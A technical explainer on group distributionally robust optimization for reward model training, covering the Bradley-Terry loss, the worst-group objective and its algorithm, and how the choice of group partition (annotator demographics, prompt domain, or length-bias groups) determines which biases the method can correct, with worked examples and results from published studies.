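# Choosing group partitions for robust reward model training

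## Reward models, groups and the worst-group loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its scores to train a language model or filter its outputs. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: a developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimizes the language model against the reward model's scores.

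Developers usually train a reward model to lower its average error over all the judgements in the dataset. But the average can be low while the model does badly on one kind of judgement, such as those made by older annotators or those about medical questions. An alternative is to sort the judgements into groups and train the model to do better on whichever group currently has the highest error. The developer sorts them with a partition, a rule that puts every judgement into exactly one group. Much of what the method can do depends on which partition the developer picks.

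### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The judgements come as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, and an annotator marks one response as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). Some annotators give graded ratings, say from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to record only which response was preferred and discard how strongly.

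To get from pairs to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each item has a hidden score, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

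The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means lowering the loss

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the chosen response leads by 3 points, the loss is about 0.05. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and if the chosen response trails by 3 points, it is about 3.05. The middle figure is a useful landmark, because a model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of exactly 0.69 on every pair. A group whose mean loss lies above that would be better off, in terms of loss, with no reward model at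 all.

In practice, the reward model is an ordinary language model with its next-word prediction layer replaced by a single linear layer, which computes a score from the model's internal state at the last token of the response. The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 points to both doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

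Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. They can have a language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling, or they can train the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses score higher on average. The second method normally subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original language model, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want and, as Lambert stresses, optimizing hard against a stand-in goes wrong. Either way, mistakes in the scores affect the responses. If the reward model rates padded answers to legal questions too highly, a language model trained with it will learn to pad them.

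Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It uses the same logistic loss but replaces $r(x,y)$ with a multiple of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, than under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Much of the research on groups of preferences uses DPO. These results are suggestive for reward models because the loss has the same form, but DPO trains the language model itself, so the numbers may not carry over.

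### How a low average hides a badly served group

Take a dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and two reward models that a developer might end up with. (The figures are invented.)

| | Mean loss, group A | Mean loss, group B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Model 1 has the lower average loss, so ordinary training favours it. But its loss on group B is well above 0.69, so on those 100 pairs it does worse than a model that gives both responses the same score. This has little effect on the average because group B makes up only a tenth of the pairs. Model 2 is somewhat less accurate on group A but performs tolerably on both groups.

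Such gaps are common in ordinary classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appeared against water. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A second classifier, which judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Both networks had learned to rely on a cue that is usually reliable (the background or the person's gender), and did poorly on images where that cue was misleading.

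The evidence for reward models is thinner. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports the scores that eight leading reward models gave to text from different demographic groups. The groups' mean scores differed significantly in every model. In Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on the leaderboard the eight came from, 24 of the 28 pairs of groups differed. These differences are a reason to look for group failures, but they don't necessarily mean that the loss differs between groups, because a reward model could add a constant to the score of every response to one group's prompts and still rank all of that group's preference pairs correctly.

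### The worst-group objective and its uncertainty set

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean loss over the pairs in group $g$, $N_g$ for the number of those pairs, and $N$ for the number of pairs in all. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss $\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} L_g(\theta)$. Worst-group training minimizes the largest term instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

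The same objective has a second form, which looks more complicated and is the one that algorithms use:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

Here $q$ is a set of weights on the groups. The two forms agree because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when that group has all the weight. For Model 1 above, equal weights give 0.65, and putting all the weight on group B gives the maximum, 1.10. Ordinary training is the special case with the weights fixed at each group's share of the data.

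This second form also explains the method's formal name, group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Each choice of weights describes a dataset that the developer might have had, or might meet later: half A and half B, for instance, or nothing but B. The collection of all such datasets is the uncertainty set,

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

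where $P_g$ is the distribution of pairs within group $g$. Some authors call it the ambiguity set. Minimizing the worst-group loss is the same as minimizing the average loss on the least favourable member of this set. The training mixture is itself a member, so the worst-group loss can never be lower than the average loss.

The set allows the proportions of the groups to change, but not the data within each group. It contains a dataset with ten times as many pairs from group B, but none in which group B's prompts have become longer or its annotators have changed their minds. Jian and Yang (2026) start from this limitation in *TPO* and add separate protection against changes in the prompts and in the labels within each group. Groups are a way to put prior knowledge into the set. Without them, one could protect against every dataset within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa and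 colleagues argue that such a broad set contains implausible datasets and that training for them makes a model too pessimistic.

Counting each pair from a small group more heavily is a simpler alternative, and it can be enough when unequal group size is the only problem. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO on a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Weighting by inverse group size brought the worst group to 64.8% accuracy, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The rare group was not the hardest to learn, and the fixed weights overemphasized it at the expense of the others. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated difficulty from size by using synthetic preferences and DPO with two groups of equal size but unequal difficulty.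 Weighting by size has no effect in that case, but the worst-group method still lowered the worst loss.

### One training step

Computing every group's exact loss before each update would be far too slow for a large model. The algorithm works from one pair at a time (in practice, a small batch) and keeps a running set of weights. In the version by Ramesh and colleagues, restated here for a reward model, each step goes like this:

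1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset and look up its group $g$. Groups therefore come up in proportion to their size.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp\!\big(\eta_q \frac{N}{N_g} \ell\big)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again. The other groups' weights shrink a little as a result.
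4. Update the model with a weighted gradient step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \frac{N}{N_g} q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate.

(Their pseudocode drops the minus sign from the loss. The steps only make sense with it restored.)

Suppose the two groups from the table start with weights of 0.5 each, $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and the model currently performs like Model 1. If the next pair comes from group B and has a loss of 1.10, then $N/N_g = 10$ and the group's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.11}$, or about 1.12. After renormalizing, group B has a weight of 0.527 and group A has 0.473. The pair's gradient then counts 5.3 times as much as it would in ordinary training. A pair from group A with a loss of 0.20 would instead have changed the weights by less than a thousandth, and its gradient would have counted 0.56 times as much as in ordinary training.

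The factor $N/N_g$ is there to offset group size. Group A comes up nine times as often as group B, and without a correction it would collect nine times as many increases in its weight, however well the model was doing on it. With the correction, each group's exponent grows on average by $\eta_q$ times its mean loss per step, so only the difficulty of the groups matters. (The price is that a single pair from a tiny group can push the model a long way.)

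After many steps, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total loss so far, so even a modest gap in loss adds up. If the losses in the example never changed, group B would hold more than 99.9% of the weight after 1,000 steps. In practice, as weight moves to group B, the model improves on it, the group's loss falls, and its weight grows more slowly.

Sagawa and colleagues chose this gradual scheme because they had found an earlier algorithm, which targeted only the worst group at every step, to be unstable. Their version has no $N/N_g$ factor. Their convergence proof instead assumes that every group comes up equally often, which has the same effect. The proof shows that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best achievable value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, but only if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has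 a single valley. That condition holds for a reward model in which the developer trains just the final linear layer, but not for a whole neural network, where the case for the algorithm is that it has worked in experiments. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time.

Group DRO can also fail completely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their celebrity classifier until it fit the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Once the loss is near zero on every training example, it is near zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group against 25.0% for ordinary training, and lost about three points of average accuracy. Reward models are probably less prone to this failure, since developers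 usually train them for only one pass, as Lambert notes, and contested preferences tend to keep the loss away from zero. However, these results are on images, and a large reward model that has memorized its preference pairs would have the same problem.

Even when it works, the objective may be stricter than a developer wants. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too conservative and propose a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst-group loss, with a parameter that sets the balance. They leave open how to choose the parameter.

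### Where the method came from, and two things called GRPO

Group DRO existed before it was applied to preferences. Sagawa and colleagues credit the idea to Hu and colleagues (2018), who were considering changes in label frequency, and to Oren and colleagues (2019), who trained language models on text from several sources. Sagawa and colleagues made it work for large neural classifiers, contributing the algorithm above and the finding about overfitting.

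Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-group loss to preference data in 2024. They start with the worst-group loss of a reward model and substitute the DPO expression for the reward, so they end up training a language model. Their main experiment on real data used survey answers from five countries. They also add the group's name to the prompt, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the method. This lets the model give the same response different scores for different groups. Sagawa's classifiers don't take the group as an input, and neither does a typical reward model. If two groups disagree about the same pair of responses, such a reward model can only give one score difference for both.

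The abbreviation GRPO has two meanings. Ramesh and colleagues used it for their method, group robust preference optimization, but most people now use it for group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced three months earlier. In that method, the "group" is a set of responses sampled from the model, and the algorithm judges each response against a baseline computed from the scores of the whole set. It does not partition the data or consider a worst case. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, list "GRPO" among their fine-tuning methods and mean the robust one, as do Jian and Yang. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO, with prompts grouped by difficulty, on top of group relative policy optimization. Writing out the full name of the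 robust method avoids the ambiguity.

### Three ways to draw the groups

Neither the objective nor the algorithm depends on where the groups come from. Three families of partition are the natural candidates for preference data.

One way to group preference pairs is by the annotator's age, country, gender or another demographic attribute. Another is by the prompt's topic, such as mathematics, medical advice or safety. A third is by a bias attribute, a surface feature such as length or formatting that the reward model may be using in place of quality. A pair is bias-aligned if the chosen response has more of the feature than the rejected one, and bias-conflicting if it has less.

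Suppose an annotator aged 67 compares two responses to a prompt about how to get rid of old paint thinner, one of 300 words and one of 90, and chooses the shorter one. A partition by age puts this pair with the older annotators. A partition by prompt domain puts it in safety, with questions about medicines and gas leaks. If the suspected bias is length, the pair is bias-conflicting because the annotator chose the shorter response.

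Of the three tags, the annotator's age does not depend on the text, the domain depends only on the prompt, and the length tag depends on both the responses and the label. If the annotator had chosen the longer response, the pair would have moved to the opposite length group, but its other two tags would not have changed. The length tag is closest to the groups used by Sagawa and colleagues, who crossed a suspect feature, such as the background of a photograph, with the correct label. Ramesh and colleagues describe groups of people and groups of topics, which correspond to the other two tags.

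Groups don't need a human description. Jian and Yang used a clustering algorithm to sort their examples into six groups by text similarity, then changed the mix of groups at test time. With DPO, their group-weighting component alone raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% on one small language model and left it at 83.4% on another. That is very little improvement for a method meant to handle this kind of shift, and far less than Sagawa and colleagues got from groups built around a known weakness. The tasks and models differ too much for the comparison to prove anything about the choice of groups, but it does show that having a partition is not enough to ensure a large improvement.

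## Which failures a partition allows the loss to correct

Worst-group training can change only the weight on each group, so a partition helps against a failure only if moving weight between its groups can make the failure add more to the loss. If every group contains the failure to the same degree, no reweighting can do this, however high the loss. Even then, reweighting changes what the model learns only if the model cannot fit all the groups at once or has too little data to learn how.

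### What the weights can reach

Take any property that a preference pair either has or lacks, for example that the annotator chose the longer response. Let $p_g$ be the share of pairs in group $g$ that have it. After reweighting, the share in the whole dataset is

$$p(q) = \sum_g q_g \, p_g$$

This is a weighted average, so it lies between the smallest and largest $p_g$. If two groups are at 60% and 70%, the weights can produce a share of 63% or 68%, but never 50%. If every group is at 65%, the share stays at 65% whatever the weights are.

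Treating a group's contents as fixed also becomes a problem when the group changes after training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, using the celebrity hair-colour task, where blond men are the rare group. None of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, against 89.3% on the usual split. The paper's method, which also guards against small changes inside each group, reached 72.1%.

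### A reward model that sees only length

Suppose a reward model knows one thing about a response, whether it is the longer of the two. It gives the longer response a score of $w$ and the shorter one a score of 0, and training can adjust only $w$. Nobody would build this model, but it isolates a length bias and one can solve it by hand. In a group where annotators chose the longer response in a share $p$ of the pairs, the mean loss is

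$$L(w) = p \log(1 + e^{-w}) + (1-p)\log(1 + e^{w})$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = p$, which means $w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The model then predicts that the longer response wins with probability $p$, the rate at which annotators preferred it.

Suppose the data now come from two prompt domains of equal size. Annotators chose the longer response in 70% of the pairs in domain 1 and in 60% of the pairs in domain 2. The table shows the mean loss on each domain, and on the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, for three ways of training.

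| Training objective | $w$ | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Worst domain | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Worst of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Average training uses the overall share of 65%, so $w = \log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. In minimax training over the domains, domain 2 has the higher loss at every positive $w$, so all the weight moves to it and $w$ settles at $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The length bias shrinks by about a third but no further, because no mixture of these domains has a share below 60%.

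The partition into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs has no such floor. By definition, annotators chose the longer response in every bias-aligned pair and in no bias-conflicting pair, so the group weights can set the share of pairs favoring the longer response anywhere from 0 to 100%. A positive $w$ raises the loss on bias-conflicting pairs above 0.69 and a negative $w$ raises the loss on bias-aligned pairs above 0.69, so the best compromise is $w = 0$.

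If both domains were at 65% instead, minimax training over domains would give $w = 0.62$, the same as average training. The same would be true of ten domains, or of annotators grouped by age, if every group were at 65%. The worst-group loss would equal the average loss, so a developer watching the group losses would see nothing wrong.

For a dataset with share $p$, the lowest loss this model can reach is largest when $p$ is one half, because length then doesn't help predict the choice. Minimax training therefore ends up at the least predictable dataset it can reach, which is the one with $p$ closest to one half. If annotators favour longer responses overall, removing the bias completely requires a partition with at least one group in which they chose the longer response no more than half the time.

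Shares like these occur in real data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a paper on reward models that judge text about images, reports the share of pairs with a longer chosen response in three training sets: 59.8% in VLFeedback, 67.8% in RLHF-V and 31.5% in POVID. Ignoring ties, a length-only model trained on the first two, with each dataset as a group, could get no lower than $w = 0.40$. With POVID as a third group it could reach 0, for instance with 49% of the weight on POVID and the rest on RLHF-V. Grouping by source would then work as well as grouping by length, but only by luck, because POVID's chosen responses happen to be shorter more often than longer. POVID's rejected responses are standard answers with hallucinations inserted, which probably made many of them longer.

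A length-only model with $w = 0$ has learned nothing, but a real reward model can learn from other features. Suppose the model can also identify the better response and gives it $v$ extra points. Annotators chose the better response in 80% of pairs and, independently, the longer one in 65%. Minimizing the average loss gives $v = 1.39$ and $w = 0.62$. The resulting loss is 0.33 on bias-aligned pairs and 0.73 on bias-conflicting pairs, where the model does worse than one that scores every response the same. Minimax training over these two groups keeps $v$ at 1.39 and sets $w$ to 0. Both groups then have a loss of 0.50, and the average loss rises only from 0.47 to 0.50.

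### When the model can fit every group anyway

The length-only model has to use the same $w$ in both domains. A real reward model reads the prompt, so it can recognize the domain and learn a separate length weight for each: 0.85 where annotators chose the longer response 70% of the time, and 0.41 where they chose it 60% of the time. Each domain then has the lowest loss that length alone allows (0.61 and 0.67), and changing the domains' weights in the loss doesn't change the solution as long as both stay above zero. Minimax training over domains therefore has no effect on this model's length bias, although it lowered the bias in the length-only model. It could also have no effect on the three image-and-text datasets, if the reward model learned to recognize POVID's style and reversed its length preference only there.

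Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Reweighting prompt domains is an example. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) trace the classic result to Shimodaira (2000). If the model family contains the true relationship, ordinary maximum likelihood finds it with or without weights. If it doesn't, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best fit depends on where the inputs are, so the weights determine which line training finds. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that the same holds for kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible family of models. They also suggest that adding parameters makes a model less sensitive to the weights, because it can fit the true relationship more closely everywhere.

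Limited data alone does not make weights useful. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model family contains the true model, unweighted training uses data about as efficiently as any method can, and more efficiently than weighted training. The difficult case is a model flexible enough to fit its training data in many ways, some of which rely on a shortcut.

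The waterbird photographs are such a case. A large network could learn to recognize birds against any background, but the training set has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues applied a strong penalty on large parameters, so the network could no longer fit every photograph. With ordinary training, it misclassified most of the rare ones, and its accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% on the training photographs and 21.3% on new ones. With group DRO and the same kind of penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 97.5% on the training photographs and 84.6% on new ones.

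Without such a limit, the weights can lose all effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved this for linear models with more parameters than training examples and for very wide neural networks, provided the weights converge to positive values. In the linear case with a squared-error loss, every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the proportions of that combination, but from a given starting point only one reachable set of parameters fits every example perfectly, and training ends there whatever the weights were. On a toy problem with six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. A penalty helps only if it is large enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

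Reward models probably don't fit their training data that closely, but there are still reasons to expect weighting to have less effect on large ones. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier experiments found that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) adds that the failures of weighting in neural networks trained by gradient descent all involved losses that shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident, as a reward model's logistic loss does.

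Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups are harder to fit at the same time. The input shows which response is longer but not which one the annotator chose, so the model cannot infer from it which group a pair belongs to. Where the choice is uncertain, raising the longer response's score lowers the loss on one group and raises it on the other. Adding capacity does not remove this conflict unless the model memorizes the labels, so the group weights still matter.

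### The first tests of imperfect partitions

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, were early to show that group DRO can fail because of how the data is divided into groups. They call a partition clean if each group contains only one combination of label and misleading feature. Some weighting of the groups then makes the feature independent of the label. In an imperfect partition, groups contain several combinations, and no weighting of the groups makes the feature independent of the label.

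They give a small example with two groups. In group 1, examples with the feature always have label 1, and examples without it are split evenly between labels 0 and 1. In group 2, examples without the feature always have label 0, and examples with it are split evenly. If half of each group's examples have the feature, then feature and label agree in 75% of each group, and therefore in 75% of any mixture of the two. Moving weight to group 2 weakens the link between having the feature and label 1, but it strengthens the link between lacking the feature and label 0 by the same amount.

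Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify hair colour, logical relations between sentences and toxic tweets. They measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups, even when they trained with imperfect ones.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Their method, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
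| Sentence relations | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With imperfect groups, group DRO lost nearly all of its advantage. For the first two tasks, this is partly by design, since Zhou and colleagues constructed the groups to conflict. The tweets are better evidence because their imperfect groups were four dialects of English, which is how a developer concerned about dialect might divide the data. The classifier had learned to associate some dialects with toxicity, and a dialect group contains both tweets that fit this association and tweets that contradict it. When the researchers instead used a clustering algorithm to form eight groups of tweets, group DRO reached only 32.8%.

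Their remedy weights each example as well as each group, so the highest-loss examples within a group can count for more. This extends the uncertainty set beyond mixtures of whole groups. It also lowered average accuracy compared with ordinary training, from 95.9% to 89.3% on hair colour and from 79.7% to 72.0% on tweets.

Later methods also account for variation within groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) computes a weight for every training image. The two rare groups of bird photographs received average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where 1 is neutral, but weights also varied within groups. A waterbird against a background of part land and part water received a higher weight than one on open water. For preference pairs and DPO, Jian and Yang's protection against label changes inside a group reduces to an extra penalty on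 the margin between the two responses. These methods depend less on a good partition, but they still require assumptions about which changes inside a group are plausible.

### Many partitions of the same data

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of how the choice of groups affects the result. It was motivated by a real classifier that diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately for one sex than for the other. Researchers tried balancing the sexes in the training data and altering sex-specific regions of the images, but neither closed the gap. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the classifier was using them as signs of disease. On test data balanced for these objects, it was equally accurate for both sexes.

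Alloula and colleagues recreated this structure in four datasets. Each has a label $Y$ to predict, a shortcut attribute $A$, and a second attribute $S$ that plays the role of the patient's sex.

| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Shortcut $A$ | Second attribute $S$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
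| Celebrity photographs | Blonde hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Online comments | Toxicity | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, $A$ agrees with $Y$ in 95% of the examples with $S = 0$ and in 80% of those with $S = 1$, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, all eight combinations of $A$, $Y$ and $S$ are equally common, so $A$ does not help predict $Y$. Ordinary training produced models that relied on $A$. On the digits, accuracy fell from 94% on held-out data with the same bias to 70% on the unbiased test set. On the X-rays, it fell from 90% to 66%.

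They then trained 306 models, using four methods for reducing bias and up to 15 groupings. Group DRO and resampling, which draws from every group equally often, change how much weight each group gets in training. The other two methods change the model, either by giving each group its own output layer or by making the groups' internal representations more similar. They measured success by AUC on the unbiased test set, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

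The grouping made a large difference. Compared with ordinary training, some groupings raised the AUC by more than 0.07 and others lowered it by up to 0.08. (With groups based on $S$, one of the methods that change the model lost 0.14 on the digits.) The pattern was similar across all four datasets. Weighting methods did well with groups that combined $A$ and $Y$, and poorly with groups that did not.

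Grouping by $S$ lowered the AUC in 10 of the 16 experiments, each of which paired one method with one dataset. The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for. A developer would have had good reason to group by $S$, because accuracy differed between its groups on held-out data with the same bias as the training data. The gap was 12 percentage points between the sexes for the X-ray classifier, and 10 points between comments that mentioned religion and those that didn't for the comment classifier.

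To explain the pattern, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each partition can bring the training data to the unbiased test data. They describe a dataset by the shares of the eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$, and measure its distance from the unbiased one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(q) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \log \frac{1/8}{P_q(j)}$$

where $P_q(j)$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match this formula.) The divergence is 0 if all eight shares are equal. The next table lists the smallest divergence that each partition allows and the range of agreement between $A$ and $Y$ that its weights can produce, which follows from the design. The last two columns show the accuracy for the worse-served value of $S$ and the gap between the two values, averaged over both weighting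 methods and all four datasets.

| Groups | Agreement of $A$ and $Y$ within reach | Smallest divergence | Accuracy, worse value of $S$ | Gap in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 87.5% | 0.527 | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 87.5% | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $A$ | 87.5% | 0.527 | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| $S$ | 80–95% | 0.527 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 80–95% | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.074 |
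| $A$ and $Y$ | 0–100% | 0.113 | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $A$ agrees or disagrees with $Y$ | 0–100% | 0.113 | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 0–100% | 0 | 0.792 | 0.020 |

This is like the length example, with $A$ in place of length. Weights on $S$ can lower the agreement only from 87.5% to 80%, while the unbiased data has 50%. Grouping by $A$ alone does not help weighting methods even though $A$ is the shortcut, because 87.5% of the examples in each $A$ group still follow it. The groups have to separate the examples that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it, which requires using the label. Preference pairs would therefore have to be grouped by whether the annotator chose the longer response, not just by how long the responses are.

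Weighting groups based on $A$ and $Y$ doesn't bring the divergence to zero, because 80% of the examples in which $A$ contradicts $Y$ have $S = 1$, and the weights don't correct that imbalance. Adding $S$ to the group definition removes the imbalance. Splitting the groups further at random didn't change the divergence or significantly change the results.

Across datasets and both weighting methods, the correlation between the smallest divergence and the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. This is a close fit, but most of the partitions fall into two clusters, those that can break the link between $A$ and $Y$ and those that cannot, so the correlation shows less about finer differences between partitions.

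The divergence also explains why mislabelled groups did less damage than one might expect. Alloula and colleagues assigned wrong group labels to up to half of the examples in the $A$-and-$Y$ groups. Performance declined once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but group DRO and resampling still beat ordinary training. Even at 50%, the smallest divergence was only 0.118 for group DRO and 0.189 for resampling. Bias-conflicting examples were still more concentrated in some groups than in others, which is enough for the group weights to work.

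The divergence does not explain why bad groupings did harm. Random groups have the same divergence as ordinary training, so they should have made no difference, yet they generally lowered the AUC. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods perform slightly worse than ordinary training when they have no bias to correct. In the averages above, the harm is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of about 0.02 in the accuracy column), whereas the benefit of grouping by $A$ and $Y$ is well above it.

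### Why another grouping closed the gap in $S$

Of these partitions, those built on $A$ and $Y$ most improved accuracy for the worse-served value of $S$. Grouping by $S$ itself left that accuracy at 0.694, while grouping by $A$ and $Y$ raised it to 0.779 and halved the gap.

This is because the gap between the two values of $S$ comes from the classifier's reliance on $A$, not from $S$ itself. A classifier that used only $A$ would be right on 95% of the training examples with $S = 0$ and 80% of those with $S = 1$, a difference of 15 points. Giving more weight to the examples with $S = 1$ still favors this shortcut, because it gives the right label for 80% of them. Giving more weight to the examples in which $A$ contradicts $Y$ means that the shortcut no longer lowers the loss, and once the classifier stops using it, the gap largely disappears.

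A similar mechanism could plausibly arise in reward models. Suppose a reward model is less accurate on older annotators' choices because it favours long responses and older annotators choose short ones more often. Grouping by age would reduce the length bias only as far as the older group's share of longer choices allows. Grouping by length would address the cause and help the older annotators as well. If older annotators instead disagree with younger ones about what makes an answer good, length groups would do little for them. The accuracy gap alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the age groups separately within the bias-aligned pairs and the bias-conflicting pairs can help. If the gap mostly disappears within both types, length is the more likely cause.

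Alloula and colleagues' experiments support the first of these explanations more than the second. The researchers used ordinary classifiers and a measurable bias they had planted, and they knew exactly what the unbiased data should look like. They did not study groups whose members would label the same example differently, which is the usual concern with annotators from different backgrounds. Nobody can calculate the divergence for a preference dataset without first deciding what an unbiased one would contain.

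### High loss is not the same as bias

Group DRO doesn't calculate a divergence either, since it sets its weights from the loss. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation uses the best weights group DRO could reach, which it may not have reached in practice, but they consider the worst-group loss a reasonable proxy in their setting. It is also a good proxy in the length example, because the least predictable dataset there is the unbiased one.

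A group can have a high loss for other reasons, such as careless labelling. Suppose the model that uses both quality and length is trained with a third group, whose annotators chose at random. The lowest possible loss on that group is 0.69, which a model reaches only by giving both responses in each pair the same reward. The worst-group loss therefore cannot be lower than 0.69, and it equals 0.69 only when $v$ and $w$ are both 0. Minimax training would remove the length bias, but it would also stop the model from using quality. A larger reward model that could identify the noisy group from its prompts would avoid this, because it could give equal rewards on that group alone.

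*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes a milder version of the problem in simple classifiers. One of its synthetic tasks has a clean group and two groups with a misleading feature, one of which is small and therefore noisy. Group DRO divided its weight between the two misleading groups. The paper's method, which favours groups where training also helps the other groups, put most of its weight on the clean group. Both methods avoided the misleading feature, but group DRO had the higher worst-group loss on test data.

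High loss is also a poor guide to which groups would benefit from more weight. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on ordinary classifiers, varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100% while keeping the total fixed. One skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. A chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. Neither a group's rarity nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted whether a larger share would help it, and some of the groups with the lowest accuracy barely improved.

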